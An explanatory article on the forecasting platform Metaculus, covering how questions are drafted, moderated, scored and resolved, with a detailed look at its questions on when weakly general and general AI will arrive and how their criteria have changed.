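# Metaculus and its forecasts about artificial intelligence

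## What Metaculus is and how a question runs

Metaculus is an online forecasting platform where people state how likely they think future events are and earn scores once the outcomes are known. Two scientists, Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin, created it, and it opened in 2015. Its questions cover wars, elections, epidemics, economic figures and other subjects, and artificial intelligence is one of its stated priorities. The site combines the forecasts on each question into a headline figure called the Community Prediction, which is a median of the forecasters' latest predictions that gives more weight to recent ones. When journalists report a Metaculus forecast of when general AI will arrive, they are normally citing a Community Prediction.

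### Stating a probability instead of trading on it

Metaculus has the same purpose as a prediction market, and is often mistaken for one, but the two collect many people's beliefs in different ways. In a prediction market, participants buy and sell contracts. For example, a contract might cost 40 cents and pay one dollar if an event happens. Someone who thinks the event is 60% likely expects to gain 20 cents on each contract, and so buys. Buying raises the price, which onlookers read as a probability. A trader with more money or more confidence can buy more and move the price further.

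Metaculus asks forecasters for a probability directly instead of having them trade contracts. A forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely enters 60%, and the site combines this with everyone else's predictions. Forecasters don't stake anything, and each has one standing prediction per question, regardless of their wealth or confidence.

Gaia Dempsey, then the chief executive of Metaculus, defended this design in *Why I Reject the Comparison of Metaculus to Prediction Markets* (2023). She argued that markets exist to find prices and that their participants want profit, which one person can gain only when another loses. If the rewards grow large enough, she said, traders have a reason to manipulate the event itself. Dempsey had an interest in drawing this contrast, but a writer on the blog Entropic Thoughts who likes prediction markets, and once ran a small one for colleagues, makes a related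 complaint. The writer says a trader who knows something the others don't would be foolish to tell them, because whatever they earn from it comes at the trader's expense.

Metaculus tournaments still give forecasters some reason to keep good ideas from rivals, because they divide a pool of prize money according to performance and sharing an idea may reduce a forecaster's winnings. Metaculus also gives medals for useful comments, which encourages them to share. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* (2023), by a Metaculus employee, compared 64 yes-or-no questions that ran on both Metaculus and the market Manifold, and found Metaculus more accurate on 48 of them. However, the employee did not pick the questions at random, and Metaculus had far more forecasters on the average question.

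### From draft to score

Staff write many questions, but any logged-in user can propose one. A draft has a title, a background section, and resolution criteria, which set out how the answer will be decided. The background is meant to help forecasters, but the criteria override it when the question is resolved. Authors can edit a draft, and invite others to edit it, until reviewers accept it.

Volunteers called Community Moderators review draft questions. This typically takes a week or two, according to Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, and the moderators send back comments on drafts that are not ready. Once a question passes review, it appears on the site as "upcoming". Users can read it and object to the wording, but they cannot forecast yet.

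Forecasting starts on the open date. After that, Metaculus strongly discourages changes to the question's text, since they could alter the meaning of existing forecasts. People can enter or revise forecasts until the close date. The resolution date is the question author's estimate of when the answer will be known, and it is usually not binding.

A question about an AI benchmark went through all of this in nine months. romeodean (2024), a user of the site, asked *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?* GPQA is a test of graduate-level science questions. The question opened on 24 March 2024, closed on 31 December and resolved on 1 January 2025. The answer was 87.7, and the community's figure, from 31 forecasters, was 87.6. Forecasters could revise their numbers until the last day of the year, by which time almost every score that could count was already out, so the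 close match is less impressive than it looks. Forecasts made in April were a much harder test of foresight, and they matter too because Metaculus lets scores build up over the time a forecast stands.

Metaculus hides the Community Prediction from everyone for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't influence the rest. Forecasters can change their forecasts as often as they like until the question closes. They can also reaffirm an old forecast, which records it as their current view, or withdraw from the question.

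A withdrawal can move the Community Prediction even when nobody has changed their mind. Metaculus illustrates this with an invented five-day question. On the first day Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60%, so the median is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day with 20%, which lowers the median to 60%. Bailey withdraws after the third day, leaving forecasts of 80% and 20%, and the Community Prediction drops to 50%. Bailey keeps the scores from the first three days and earns nothing for the last two.

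Most people who lose interest in a question never withdraw their forecasts, so Metaculus does it automatically. By default, a forecast lapses after 10% of the question's lifetime unless its owner updates or reaffirms it, and the site sends a reminder beforehand. That is about a month for a ten-month question, but eighteen years for one of the best-known AI questions, which runs from 2020 to 2200, so the default does very little to clear out stale forecasts there.

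Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question. Depending on its type, they resolve it as Yes or No, or to a value or date. They can also resolve it as Ambiguous, when the facts remain too unclear, or Annulled, when the facts are clear but the question didn't cover them. Neither of these outcomes is scored. If an event settles a question early, Metaculus can move the effective closing time back to when the outcome was still uncertain, and it scores forecasts only up to that time. Each forecaster's score depends on how much probability they gave to what happened. The Baseline score compares their forecast with an impartial starting point, and the Peer score compares it with other participants' forecasts.

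### Questions with a fixed set of answers

A binary question has two possible answers, Yes and No, and forecasters give the probability of Yes. In June 2026, one AI question on Metaculus was "Will an AI created song chart on the Billboard Hot 100 before 2027?", which stood at 61.6% with 34 forecasters.

A multiple-choice question has several options, exactly one of which can turn out to be right. A forecaster's probabilities must add up to 100%, and the whole set gets a single score. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) takes its options from Aaronson, a computer scientist. In July 2025 the 230 forecasters gave 11.8% to AI-Fizzle, in which progress peters out, 27.1% to Futurama, in which AI changes life a great deal and mostly for the better, and 24.7% to AI-Dystopia, in which life changes about as much but the result is much worse. In the other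 two options, AI far exceeds human ability. Singularia, where this goes well, got 20%, and Paperclipalypse, where it destroys humanity, got 16.5%.

Question groups look similar on the screen, but they put several related questions on one page, and each is resolved and scored separately. Metaculus' *In the following years, what will be the highest LLM scores* is a group about GPQA Diamond, a harder selection from the same benchmark, with one subquestion per year. At one point the values were 87.7 for 2024, 92.8 for 2025 and 98.1 for 2026. A forecaster can answer for one year and skip the rest. If a group lists rival outcomes, the community's probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, even when only one outcome can happen, so they may total 120%, for example.

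A conditional pair links two existing questions, a parent and a child. Forecasters estimate the probability of the child twice, once supposing that the parent resolves Yes and once supposing that it resolves No. *Predict P(A|B) & P(A|B’) With New Conditional Pairs* gives an early AI example, in which the parent is whether machines reach parity with human intelligence by 2040 and the child is whether the United States restricts computing capacity before 2050. If machines reach parity by 2040, Metaculus annuls the "if No" forecasts and scores only the "if Yes" ones. The parent must be binary, but Metaculus later allowed children whose answer is a number on a continuous scale.

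The two forecasts in a conditional pair can differ even if the condition wouldn't cause the outcome. In the example from Metaculus' launch announcement, *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), forecasters put the chance that the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below a trillion dollars at 56% if the rival search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and at 44% if it didn't. Part of that 12-point gap could reflect harm that Bing would do to Google. But a third development could also help Bing and hurt Alphabet, and the pair doesn't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. Metaculus recommends both causal pairs and pairs in which the events are only correlated.

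Pairs can also link a distant question to nearer-term ones. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, set out a main question and four shorter-term indicators that an earlier study had found informative. Four pairs join the indicators to the main question. The main question, posted by lbiii (2024), is whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. It is scheduled to resolve on 1 July 2100. At one reading, the forecast was 2%, from 76 forecasters.

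### Forecasting a number or a date

For a numeric or date question, the forecaster shapes a curve that spreads 100% of probability over a range of possible answers. The area under the curve between two dates is the probability that the answer falls between them. One slider moves the peak of the curve, and others change its shape. A second view shows the cumulative curve, which gives, for each date, the probability that the answer comes earlier.

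Three points on the cumulative curve summarize the forecast. The median is the date at which the curve reaches 50%, so the forecaster thinks the answer is equally likely to fall before or after that date. The lower quartile is the date at which the curve reaches 25%, and the upper quartile is the date at which it reaches 75%. Half the probability lies between the quartiles, with a quarter before the lower one and a quarter after the upper one.

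The author makes the lower and upper bounds of the range each closed or open. A closed bound suits an answer that cannot lie outside the range, such as a vote share between 0 and 100%. An open bound lets forecasters put some probability beyond it. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the biological human population?* (2024) has open bounds at 5 billion and 15 billion people (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Its 28 forecasters had a median of 8.84 billion, with 3% of the probability below the range and 0.5% above it. Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) is about percentage scores on a test called Humanity's Last Exam, and its display has no rows for answers outside the range.

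The date question people quote most is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), where "weakly general" means that one system passes a particular list of tests. At the end of August 2025, it had 1,674 forecasters. The Community Prediction had a median of 19 April 2027, a lower quartile of 9 January 2026 and an upper quartile of 5 June 2030. Quoting only the median leaves out the one-in-four chance the community gave to such a system taking until after June 2030. The upper quartile was more than three years after the median, while the lower quartile was only fifteen months before it.

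A further 2.3% lay beyond the open upper bound in the year 2200. That portion covers both later dates and "never", because Metaculus resolves a date question as above its range if the event has not happened by the upper bound. Another 0.1% lay before March 2020, which was already more than five years in the past.

In the ten months to June 2026, the median date on Metaculus moved later by fourteen months, to 23 June 2028. The quartiles were 11 November 2026 and March 2032.

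Some forecasters hold a view that a single hump cannot express. Metaculus lets them combine up to five, each a logistic distribution, a bell-like curve, and give each a weight. Suppose someone thinks that current methods will probably produce general AI around the start of 2029 but that, if they fail, the next chance comes around 2050. The forecaster gives the early hump a weight of 60% and the late one 40%. The cumulative curve is then

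F(t) = 0.6 · F₁(t) + 0.4 · F₂(t), where each Fᵢ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/sᵢ)).

Here m is the centre of a hump and s sets its width. If the early hump on its own has quartiles two years either side of its centre, and the late one five years either side, the combined forecast has a lower quartile in spring 2028, a median in late 2031 and an upper quartile in late 2047. The median falls nearly three years after the early peak, where the curve is already dropping, because half of the probability must lie on each side of it. That is outside both periods the forecaster had in mind, so someone who saw only "2031" would badly misunderstand the forecast.

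### What reputation means on the site

Outside the tournaments, the reward for forecasting is mostly a public record. Metaculus scores forecasts on every resolved question, ranks members on leaderboards for accuracy, comments and question writing, and awards medals each year. Medals and ranks appear on a forecaster's profile. A good record can also lead to paid work. Metaculus pays Pro Forecasters to work on projects for partners. It recruits most of them from among the members with the best results, and asks for at least 75 resolved questions and a year of experience. Dempsey reported in 2023 that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had hired a Metaculus forecaster with over 11,000 public predictions to work on disease modelling.

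The Community Prediction uses each person's latest standing prediction and weights it by how recent it is, regardless of the person's track record. A newcomer who forecast today therefore counts for more than a gold medallist who last updated months ago. Metaculus used to compute another aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which did weight people by track record, but deprecated it in November 2024.

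## Writing an AI question and getting it approved

People who argue about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive often mean different things by it. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives one common meaning, AI that can match human abilities, but this doesn't specify which abilities or which humans. *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, describes some people who think AGI already exists because of Gato, a system that performs many different tasks, and others who think it never will. Both groups might expect the same progress in AI over the next few years and still give opposite answers about when AGI will arrive.

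Metaculus wants questions about events that people can check. It recommends a thought experiment called the Clairvoyance Test, which it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who sees the future perfectly could say for certain whether the event happens. One of Metaculus' examples of a question that fails is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" Even a clairvoyant would first need to know what counts as a goal and how to tell where it came from. Metaculus suggests replacing such a question with several narrower ones.

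### From an idea to resolution criteria

The author first has to choose an event, which can be something AI does or something that happens because of it. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post about forecasts by the group Samotsvety, includes praise for a question by Matthew Barnett, who has written several Metaculus questions on AI. He asked in what year world energy consumption would first exceed 130% of every earlier year's. The answer will be easy to look up, but very capable AI could exist for years before its economic effects appeared in the energy figures.

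The writer next defines the question's terms. Barnett's *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) shows how detailed these definitions can be. In a Turing test, judges talk to an AI and to humans and try to tell them apart. Barnett's test is "long" if it lasts at least two consecutive hours. It is "informed" if the judges and the human participants all have expert knowledge of AI and its weaknesses, and "adversarial" if they all try in good faith to expose the AI. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the human participants, which would be one person out of five.

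Authors also need to say where the answer will come from. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* gives the example of a question that resolves Yes if a journal article finds commercial speech recognition more accurate than human listeners. If an article finds speech recognition better in some settings and worse in most others, the criteria don't determine the answer. Metaculus has standard meanings for some common phrases. A "credible source" can be a journalistic or academic article, or an authority with specific knowledge of the subject, provided there is no significant controversy about whether the information is correct. Unsourced blog and social media posts generally don't qualify. "Before 2030" means before 00:00 UTC on 1 January 2030. Unless the author stresses otherwise, Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer, not what a particular source will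 publish.

The author should say how a question will resolve if its source disappears. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, offered a silver medal for a convincing imitation of a human. Metaculus opened *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) on 24 September 2021 and resolved it as Ambiguous about a month later, probably because the contest had not been held since 2019. A clause covering the end of the contest, or allowing an equivalent test, could have prevented the ambiguous resolution.

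For a numeric or date question, the author sets a range that very probably contains the answer but is no wider than necessary. The best-known AI question has a range from March 2020 to 2200. At one point, half of the community's probability lay between late December 2025 and early May 2030. The long range allows for a very late arrival, but forecasters have to fit most of their curve into a small part of it.

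When forecasting should close depends on how the answer will become known. If a company will publish a result at a fixed time, forecasting should close just before then. If an event may or may not happen, as with most AI milestones, forecasting should stay open until shortly before the resolution date. Metaculus used to recommend closing a question between half and two-thirds of the way to resolution, but dropped this advice when it changed its scoring system. It also asks question writers to use absolute dates, because someone who reads the question ten years later may not know what "in the next decade" referred to.

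### What the moderators check

Metaculus treats users' proposals as suggestions and edits them freely. Moderators can edit submitted and upcoming questions until forecasting starts, and administrators can edit them after that. The submission guidelines describe the moderators as elected volunteers, but according to the site's FAQ, Metaculus appoints them.

Metaculus gives priority to questions about AI, science, technology, health, geopolitics and effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good). Its submission guidelines also give priority to forecasts about events at least ten years away. Metaculus welcomes questions on other subjects, but drafts of these may have to wait if they need a lot of work. It also limits how many questions it approves so that each can attract enough forecasters.

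Moderators use a checklist to review questions. They check that the question has about 100 words of background and that its title matches the scope of the resolution criteria. The power to resolve the question must lie with Metaculus administrators or an outside third party, and the criteria can't rely on another Metaculus question. By default, Metaculus rejects questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, though it makes exceptions for important ones.

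The checklist also discourages questions that depend on someone saying particular words, because people under pressure tend to choose vague words. Moderators can make exceptions. In autumn 2025, Metaculus had a question on whether a major AI lab would claim that year to have developed AGI, and the forecast stood at 1%. A claim was enough for the question to resolve Yes, even if no lab had built AGI.

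Metaculus doesn't accept questions meant to predict a named person's death, and it normally rejects those that would reward someone for committing a crime to change the answer. It also considers whether a question might spread dangerous information, such as how to build a biological weapon, or whether the forecast could help cause a harmful event.

### The tests for "weakly general AI"

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, wrote its best-known AI question, number 3479, which opened on 18 January 2020. An early version was titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. In its background section, Aguirre acknowledged that AGI was hard to define precisely. He chose tests with established benchmarks, and noted that they arguably set a lower bar than another Metaculus question about machines reaching parity with humans. Metaculus later replaced "Artificial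 General Intelligence" in the title with "weakly general AI", which fits the criteria better.

A single system must be able to do four things, all of which Aguirre considered easy for a typical college-educated person:

- **Conversation.** It must reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize".
- **Common sense.** It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande dataset. These puzzles turn on what a word refers to. In "The cup didn't fit in the box because it was too big", for example, "it" must be the cup.
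- **Mathematics.** It must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from around 2015 to 2020. It has to work from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- **Learning a game.** It must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

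The system must also be "unified", which is meant to rule out four specialised programs bundled together. Aguirre's examples are a system that can explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or one that can report its progress while playing the game.

A demonstration, or a confident and credible statement by the developers, could resolve the question. The early version left disputes to Aguirre and two AI experts of his choice. Metaculus' current checklist advises against letting an author decide. A question that can resolve on a developer's statement also fits poorly with the advice about particular words, since a developer may gain from making the claim.

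### The tests for the "first general AI system"

The harder question, number 5121, is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which opened on 23 August 2020. Its standard is that "at least some humans" can do each task, so the system may need skills that most people lack. The current wording must be later than the opening date, because it refers to a model kit from around 2021. Both questions are sometimes attributed to Aguirre, but *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions* credits one to him and the other to Barnett.

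Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy of the page from March 2026, shows the first three tests. In the Turing test, participants exchange text, images and audio for two hours, and the judges ask questions designed to expose the machine. In the robotics test, the system must control suitable hardware to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people. A single demonstration is enough for either test.

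The third test requires an average score of at least 90% on multiple-choice questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which cover 57 subjects. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copied an older version of the criteria, also requires at least 75% in every subject. The third test has no such minimum, so a system could pass by scoring 95% on 53 subjects and guessing on the other four. Blind guessing earns about 25% with four options per question, which would leave the average just over 90%.

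The fourth test, which the Manifold copy gives in full, covers programming. The system must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of coding tasks, and only its first answer to each problem counts. The question also includes Aguirre's requirement of one unified system.

### Where the tests and general ability come apart

Each test stands in for a broader ability. The SAT represents mathematical reasoning, the Atari game represents learning an unfamiliar task from limited experience, and the model car represents the physical skill needed to carry out instructions in the real world. However, developers can train a system for a particular test. The unity requirement doesn't prevent this, because one neural network could be trained on all four tasks and still be poor at everything else. It could even give a plausible but inaccurate explanation of its SAT answers.

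The tasks are also short. A system that passed all of them might still be unable to run a project for several weeks, which most office jobs require in some form. These questions could therefore resolve too early for someone who takes AGI to mean AI that can replace most workers.

The Turing tests are much harder to pass by narrow training, because a judge who finds a weakness can keep returning to it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, another LessWrong essay, argues that this makes conversation the hardest of Aguirre's tests. In the 2018 final, four judges each questioned one bot and one human at a time for 25 minutes, so each bot faced a total of 100 minutes of expert questioning. A bot needed to fool half the judges to win silver.

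Chance also affects the result. If a bot were indistinguishable from a person, each judge would have a 50% chance of picking correctly. The bot would then have an 11/16 chance, or about 69%, of fooling at least two of the four judges, so it would miss the medal nearly a third of the time. Aguirre requires a system to pass "reliably" but doesn't specify how many attempts that means.

Passing a shorter test doesn't reliably show that an AI would meet these standards. A commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* pointed to a study in which participants judged GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to act human, to be the real person 73% of the time. The conversations lasted five minutes, while the Manifold question required at least two hours. In the discussion of *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, one reader accepted that AI had met Alan Turing's own standard of five minutes of questioning,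 but still found Metaculus' stricter version useful.

A very capable system could also fail for reasons unrelated to ability. It might reveal that it is an AI by showing too much knowledge, or by refusing, as a commercial chatbot would, to explain how to make a chemical weapon. Developers could train it to hide these traits, but most customers don't want an assistant that pretends to be ignorant. The SAT rule is another obstacle because developers train large models on huge amounts of text and rarely publish all of it. A leading model may well have been trained on more than ten SAT exams, and outsiders may be unable to check.

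Somebody also has to run the tests. Parallel Forecast describes a question about when AI would play the game Angry Birds at a superhuman level. Few researchers were interested in the annual contest, so the date depended mostly on whether anyone with enough money and skill would try. The same could happen with the Montezuma's Revenge and model Ferrari tests. The robotics test could delay resolution for an especially long time, because a system that did all office work as well as people, which many people would already call AGI, would still fail if it couldn't control a robot's hands.

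### Do forecasters answer the question as written?

Critics of these questions argue that people who read "general AI" in the title may forecast their own idea of it and ignore the tests. If so, the Community Prediction mixes answers to different questions, and nobody can separate them afterwards. Critics also complain that readers quote the predicted date as if it were for AI that can do everything humans can.

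The criteria err in both directions, though. Andy Matuschak, who researches software tools, called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" and thought that Metaculus' criteria described something closer to a weak superintelligence. On that view, AGI would arrive before the question resolves, but someone who cares about whether AI can replace workers might expect it to arrive later.

There is weak evidence that forecasters overlook the difficult tests. When the Loebner essay appeared, the community gave a 25% chance that a system would satisfy all of Aguirre's criteria by July 2024, and the essay's author could not imagine how this would happen. No system did, but the forecast had already implied a 75% chance of that outcome. Some people do read the terms. A trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, which is based on Aguirre's question, bet on No because of Montezuma's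 Revenge and the unity requirement.

A commenter on the LessWrong essay about definitions suggested that a set of Metaculus questions about AGI, differing only in their definitions, would be a better check. If the same people gave nearly the same dates for very different tests, they would probably be forecasting the label "AGI" rather than the tests. Dates that moved in line with the difficulty of the tests would be good evidence that the forecasters had read the definitions.

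The argument for fixed terms is that a forecast can't be scored without them. Two people who disagree about what AGI means can still forecast whether a system will assemble a model car, and later find out who was closer. Written terms also let critics point to the test they consider too easy or irrelevant. Barnett did this with his own earlier definition, commenting under the essay that it was out of date and offering his stricter Turing test instead. A forecast on fixed terms still doesn't cover every sense of AGI, and someone who needs a forecast about jobs would do better to write a question about jobs.

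### Rewriting a bad draft

*Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post inviting questions for 2026, makes a vague question precise in two steps. The first changes "Will Congress do a good job?" to whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on 1 December. The second specifies that the rating will come from the *New York Times* tracker's first update after that date.

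The Manifold market on "weak AGI" needs the same treatment. It resolves Yes if the system has been achieved and "is agreed upon by industry experts". One trader objected that industry experts are biased. The draft also doesn't say which experts count, or how many have to agree. A usable Metaculus question could cover just one of the abilities involved:

> **Will an AI system pass a two-hour Turing test before January 1, 2029?** This question resolves as Yes if a research paper first published after November 1, 2026 and before January 1, 2029 (UTC) reports a trial in which at least 50 judges each exchanged text messages with the same AI system and with an adult human, for at least two hours each, without knowing which was which. The judges must have tried to identify the human, the humans must have tried to be recognized, and at least 40% of the judges must have chosen the AI as the human.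 Otherwise, the question resolves as No, even if someone has run such a trial privately. A paper retracted before January 1, 2029 does not count. Metaculus decides whether a trial meets the conditions.

Forecasting would open on November 2, 2026 and close on December 31, 2028. The threshold is 40% because an AI that judges could not tell from a human would fool about half of them on average, and could easily fall just short of 50% by bad luck. With 50 judges, such an AI would reach 40% about 94% of the time. The new title also leaves out "weak AGI", since a chatbot could pass this test and still be unable to learn an Atari game. The main weakness is that the trial is expensive, because it takes at least 200 hours of judges' time, so the question might resolve No only because nobody paid for one.

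## Maintaining and resolving AI questions that stay open for years

Question 5121, on the first general AI system, opened in August 2020, and Metaculus scheduled it to close on 24 December 2199. Over such a long period, a company may stop publishing a figure that a question relies on, a contest may lose its sponsor, or researchers may abandon a benchmark because every new model scores near the top. Metaculus administrators then have to decide whether to change the question, leave it alone, or end it without an answer.

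### Changing the terms after people have forecast

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, because forecasters accept the terms when they take part. If administrators later change what the terms mean, someone who read them carefully may get a bad score for a sensible forecast. Administrators therefore change the terms of an open question only when necessary, and they typically record any change in the question's text and the comments.

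A clarification explains how administrators will interpret a question's terms. Metaculus considers one most appropriate when the question has only recently opened, when its criteria contradict each other, or when the clarification fills a gap without changing the meaning much. For example, suppose a question about the best score on a mathematics benchmark doesn't say whether the AI may use a calculator. In the first week, administrators can settle this with little harm because forecasters have time to adjust. Two years later, many people may have forecast assuming that calculators were allowed. Ruling out calculators then would hurt their scores, so administrators may prefer to leave the text alone and annul the question if the two readings lead to different answers.

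Users can report a problem with a question by tagging the administrators in a comment. Metaculus demands stronger evidence for a problem that nobody raised while the question was open. This gives forecasters less reason to save an objection until they know whether it would help them.

When a source disappears, administrators look for an equivalent and may annul the question if they can't find one. A question about the average price of a ransomware kit in 2022 relied on an annual Microsoft report, but that year's edition no longer included the figure. Administrators found no alternative and resolved the question as Ambiguous. A question writer can rule out substitutes in advance by asking what a particular organisation will publish.

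A source can also keep publishing but change its method. One study put the world's homicide rate in 2021 at 5.8 per 100,000 people, while the website Our World in Data, using other estimates, put it at 5.0. If the website switched to the study's data, its figure would rise by 16% even though the number of homicides had not changed. Metaculus uses the new figures if it considers the change minor. After a substantial change, it generally goes back to figures from the old method, or to another source with similar estimates, and annuls the question if neither is available. The same rule would apply to an AI benchmark whose maintainers removed faulty problems or began to allow several attempts at each one.

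### Closing, resolving and correcting a question

When an event settles a question early, some question writers want Metaculus to stop scoring at an earlier date and also treat that date as the planned close, so that forecasters don't lose points because the question ended early. Metaculus allows this retroactive closure only if the timing of the event is unknown and has no bearing on its outcome. A rocket launch usually qualifies, because a delay for bad weather is weak evidence of whether the rocket will work. A snap election doesn't, because governments tend to call elections when they expect to do well. Questions about when AI will reach a milestone don't qualify either, because the date is the outcome. Metaculus ignores clauses in older questions that break this rule.

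Administrators may also need time to decide whether an event met the criteria, but a date question still resolves to when the event happened. For question 3479, on weakly general AI, the relevant date is when a talk, paper, press release or other report first publicly described the successful system. If administrators decided in 2028 that a system announced in 2026 had met every test, the question would resolve to the 2026 announcement date. Someone who had moved their forecast to 2029 in the meantime, because no system seemed to have passed, would have been wrong.

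Metaculus can re-resolve a question if it finds that the original answer was wrong given the information available at the time. A question can also provide for a correction, such as an election question that resolves on early results and is later updated to match the official count. The general rule is less clear about evidence that emerges later. Suppose a developer credibly claimed that its system had passed the SAT test in question 3479, and a leak years later showed that the training data included hundreds of SAT exams. The original resolution would be wrong, even though it was reasonable when it was made.

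### Ending a question without an answer

Until April 2023, Metaculus used the resolution Ambiguous for every question it couldn't answer. It then introduced Annulled for questions whose wording didn't cover what happened, and kept Ambiguous for unclear facts. The choice doesn't affect scores, but later readers can see from it whether the facts or the wording prevented an answer.

A question about whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022 resolved as Ambiguous because nobody could establish how many had entered in February. Another question, on when a fusion reactor would reach ignition, resolved as Ambiguous under the old system because its author hadn't defined ignition, and researchers use the word in several ways. Metaculus now gives it as an example of a question to annul.

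Metaculus normally follows the text of the criteria when it reasonably can, even if the result disappoints people, because forecasters can't look up what the author had in mind. Sometimes the administrators have to rely on common sense. One question was about whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations, but Facebook turned out to have done so already. The author had meant the first such feature, so the administrators resolved the question as Ambiguous.

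### Questions that can only resolve as Yes or Annulled

Some questions have a clear way to resolve as Yes but not as No. Metaculus once asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million before 2023, for example through fraud or hacking. A good news report could have shown that this had happened, but to show that it hadn't, the administrators would have had to investigate every prediction market in the world. They therefore ended the question without an answer.

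Such a question rewards people for exaggerating. Suppose a forecaster thinks the event is 30% likely. Metaculus bases its scores on the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome, so if both answers are possible, entering a probability q has an expected log score of

0.3 × ln(q) + 0.7 × ln(1 − q).

This expected score is highest when q is 0.3, which is what the forecaster believes. But if No leads to annulment, the second term drops out and leaves 0.3 × ln(q), which keeps rising as q approaches 1. A forecast of 30% then has an expected score of −0.36, while 99% has −0.003. The forecaster would do best to enter the highest probability the site allows, even for an event they consider unlikely.

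Metaculus therefore believes it should annul these questions even if the event clearly happens. If it resolved them as Yes, experienced users would learn to forecast high whenever they saw that a question could not resolve as No. The Kyiv question had the same problem. Because of the doubt about February, it could no longer resolve as No, so keeping it open for the rest of the year would have rewarded people for forecasting Yes.

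AI has many possible questions of this kind because companies do much of their work in private. A leak could prove that a company had secretly trained a system above a certain size, but it would be very hard to prove that no company had. Question writers can avoid the problem by asking about public reports and stating that the question resolves as No if none appears by the deadline. For example, a question on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it could clearly resolve as No if OpenAI made no such claim in that time, and Metaculus resolved it as No.

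### Two AI contests that ended

Aguirre's first test for weakly general AI is a Turing test "of the type" that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. The last Loebner contest with judges took place in 2018. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, the organisers held it once more in 2019, in a very different format, apparently without judges, and then discontinued it. The essay takes Aguirre's criterion to mean the older format, which is surely right, since a contest without judges isn't a Turing test.

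Question 3479 could still be resolved because the words "of the type" let a similar contest count, and anyone can hold one. Question 8025 asked about the silver medal itself, so no other contest could count. It attracted only five forecasters, whose median was July 2031. Metaculus had planned to keep it open until 14 March 2025 but resolved it as Ambiguous in October 2021, when that was the only option for a question without an answer. If Metaculus did this because the contest had ended, Annulled would fit better today, because what had happened was clear but the question didn't cover it.

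Question 401, *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, was about a different competition, based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, the pronoun puzzles that Aguirre also uses in his second test. A user named Anthony asked whether that year's contest would bring "significant progress". The community of 72 forecasters gave this a 33% chance, and the question resolved as Ambiguous. The question was weak from the start because it relied on a single year's contest and people could disagree about how much progress was significant.

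The second test in question 3479 avoids both because it sets a numerical threshold and researchers can run a model on a published set of puzzles long after a contest has ended. But they may not bother once the puzzles have become too easy to be interesting.

### What Metaculus has changed in questions 3479 and 5121

Metaculus's most visible change to question 3479 was to remove "Artificial General Intelligence" from its title, though one of the page's web addresses still contains a version of the old title. The resolution criteria, which used to define "an artificial general intelligence", now define "AI system". The tests stayed the same, so the new wording shouldn't have affected anyone who was forecasting from the criteria, but it may well have affected people who were going by the title.

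Administrators have also clarified the Turing test criterion, filling in a missing detail from the Loebner contest, which the criteria already mentioned. Judges in past Loebner contests had asked the chatbots Winograd puzzles, so the administrators concluded that the criterion means an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. A contest in which members of the public chat to a bot for fun wouldn't count.

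The third possible change is to the limit on SAT exams in the training data. *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), Our World in Data's reprint of Aguirre's question, includes the limit but allows training on other mathematics problems that are arguably distinct from SAT exams. Some people who quote the criteria online leave out the limit. Metaculus may have removed it at some point, or the people quoting the criteria may have shortened the text.

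For question 5121, Metaculus made the multiple-choice knowledge test easier by dropping the minimum score of 75% in every subject. *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025) quoted criteria that still included the minimum in February 2025, but Metaculus had removed it by late February 2026. By then, it had also replaced the link to the model car's assembly guides with one to an archived copy from January 2025, presumably because the original page had disappeared or might soon.

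Replacing a link is harmless. Dropping the 75% minimum is a real change to the terms, but it probably did little damage to existing forecasts. A system has to pass all four tests, so the question can't resolve until it has passed the hardest one. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates on which AI could first pass each test, the answer can't be earlier than the latest of the four:

T ≥ max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄).

A forecaster who expected AI to pass the knowledge test by 2027 but not the robotics test until 2032 had no reason to change their date when the knowledge test became easier. The change mattered only to forecasters who thought a subject in which AI was weak might be the last obstacle.

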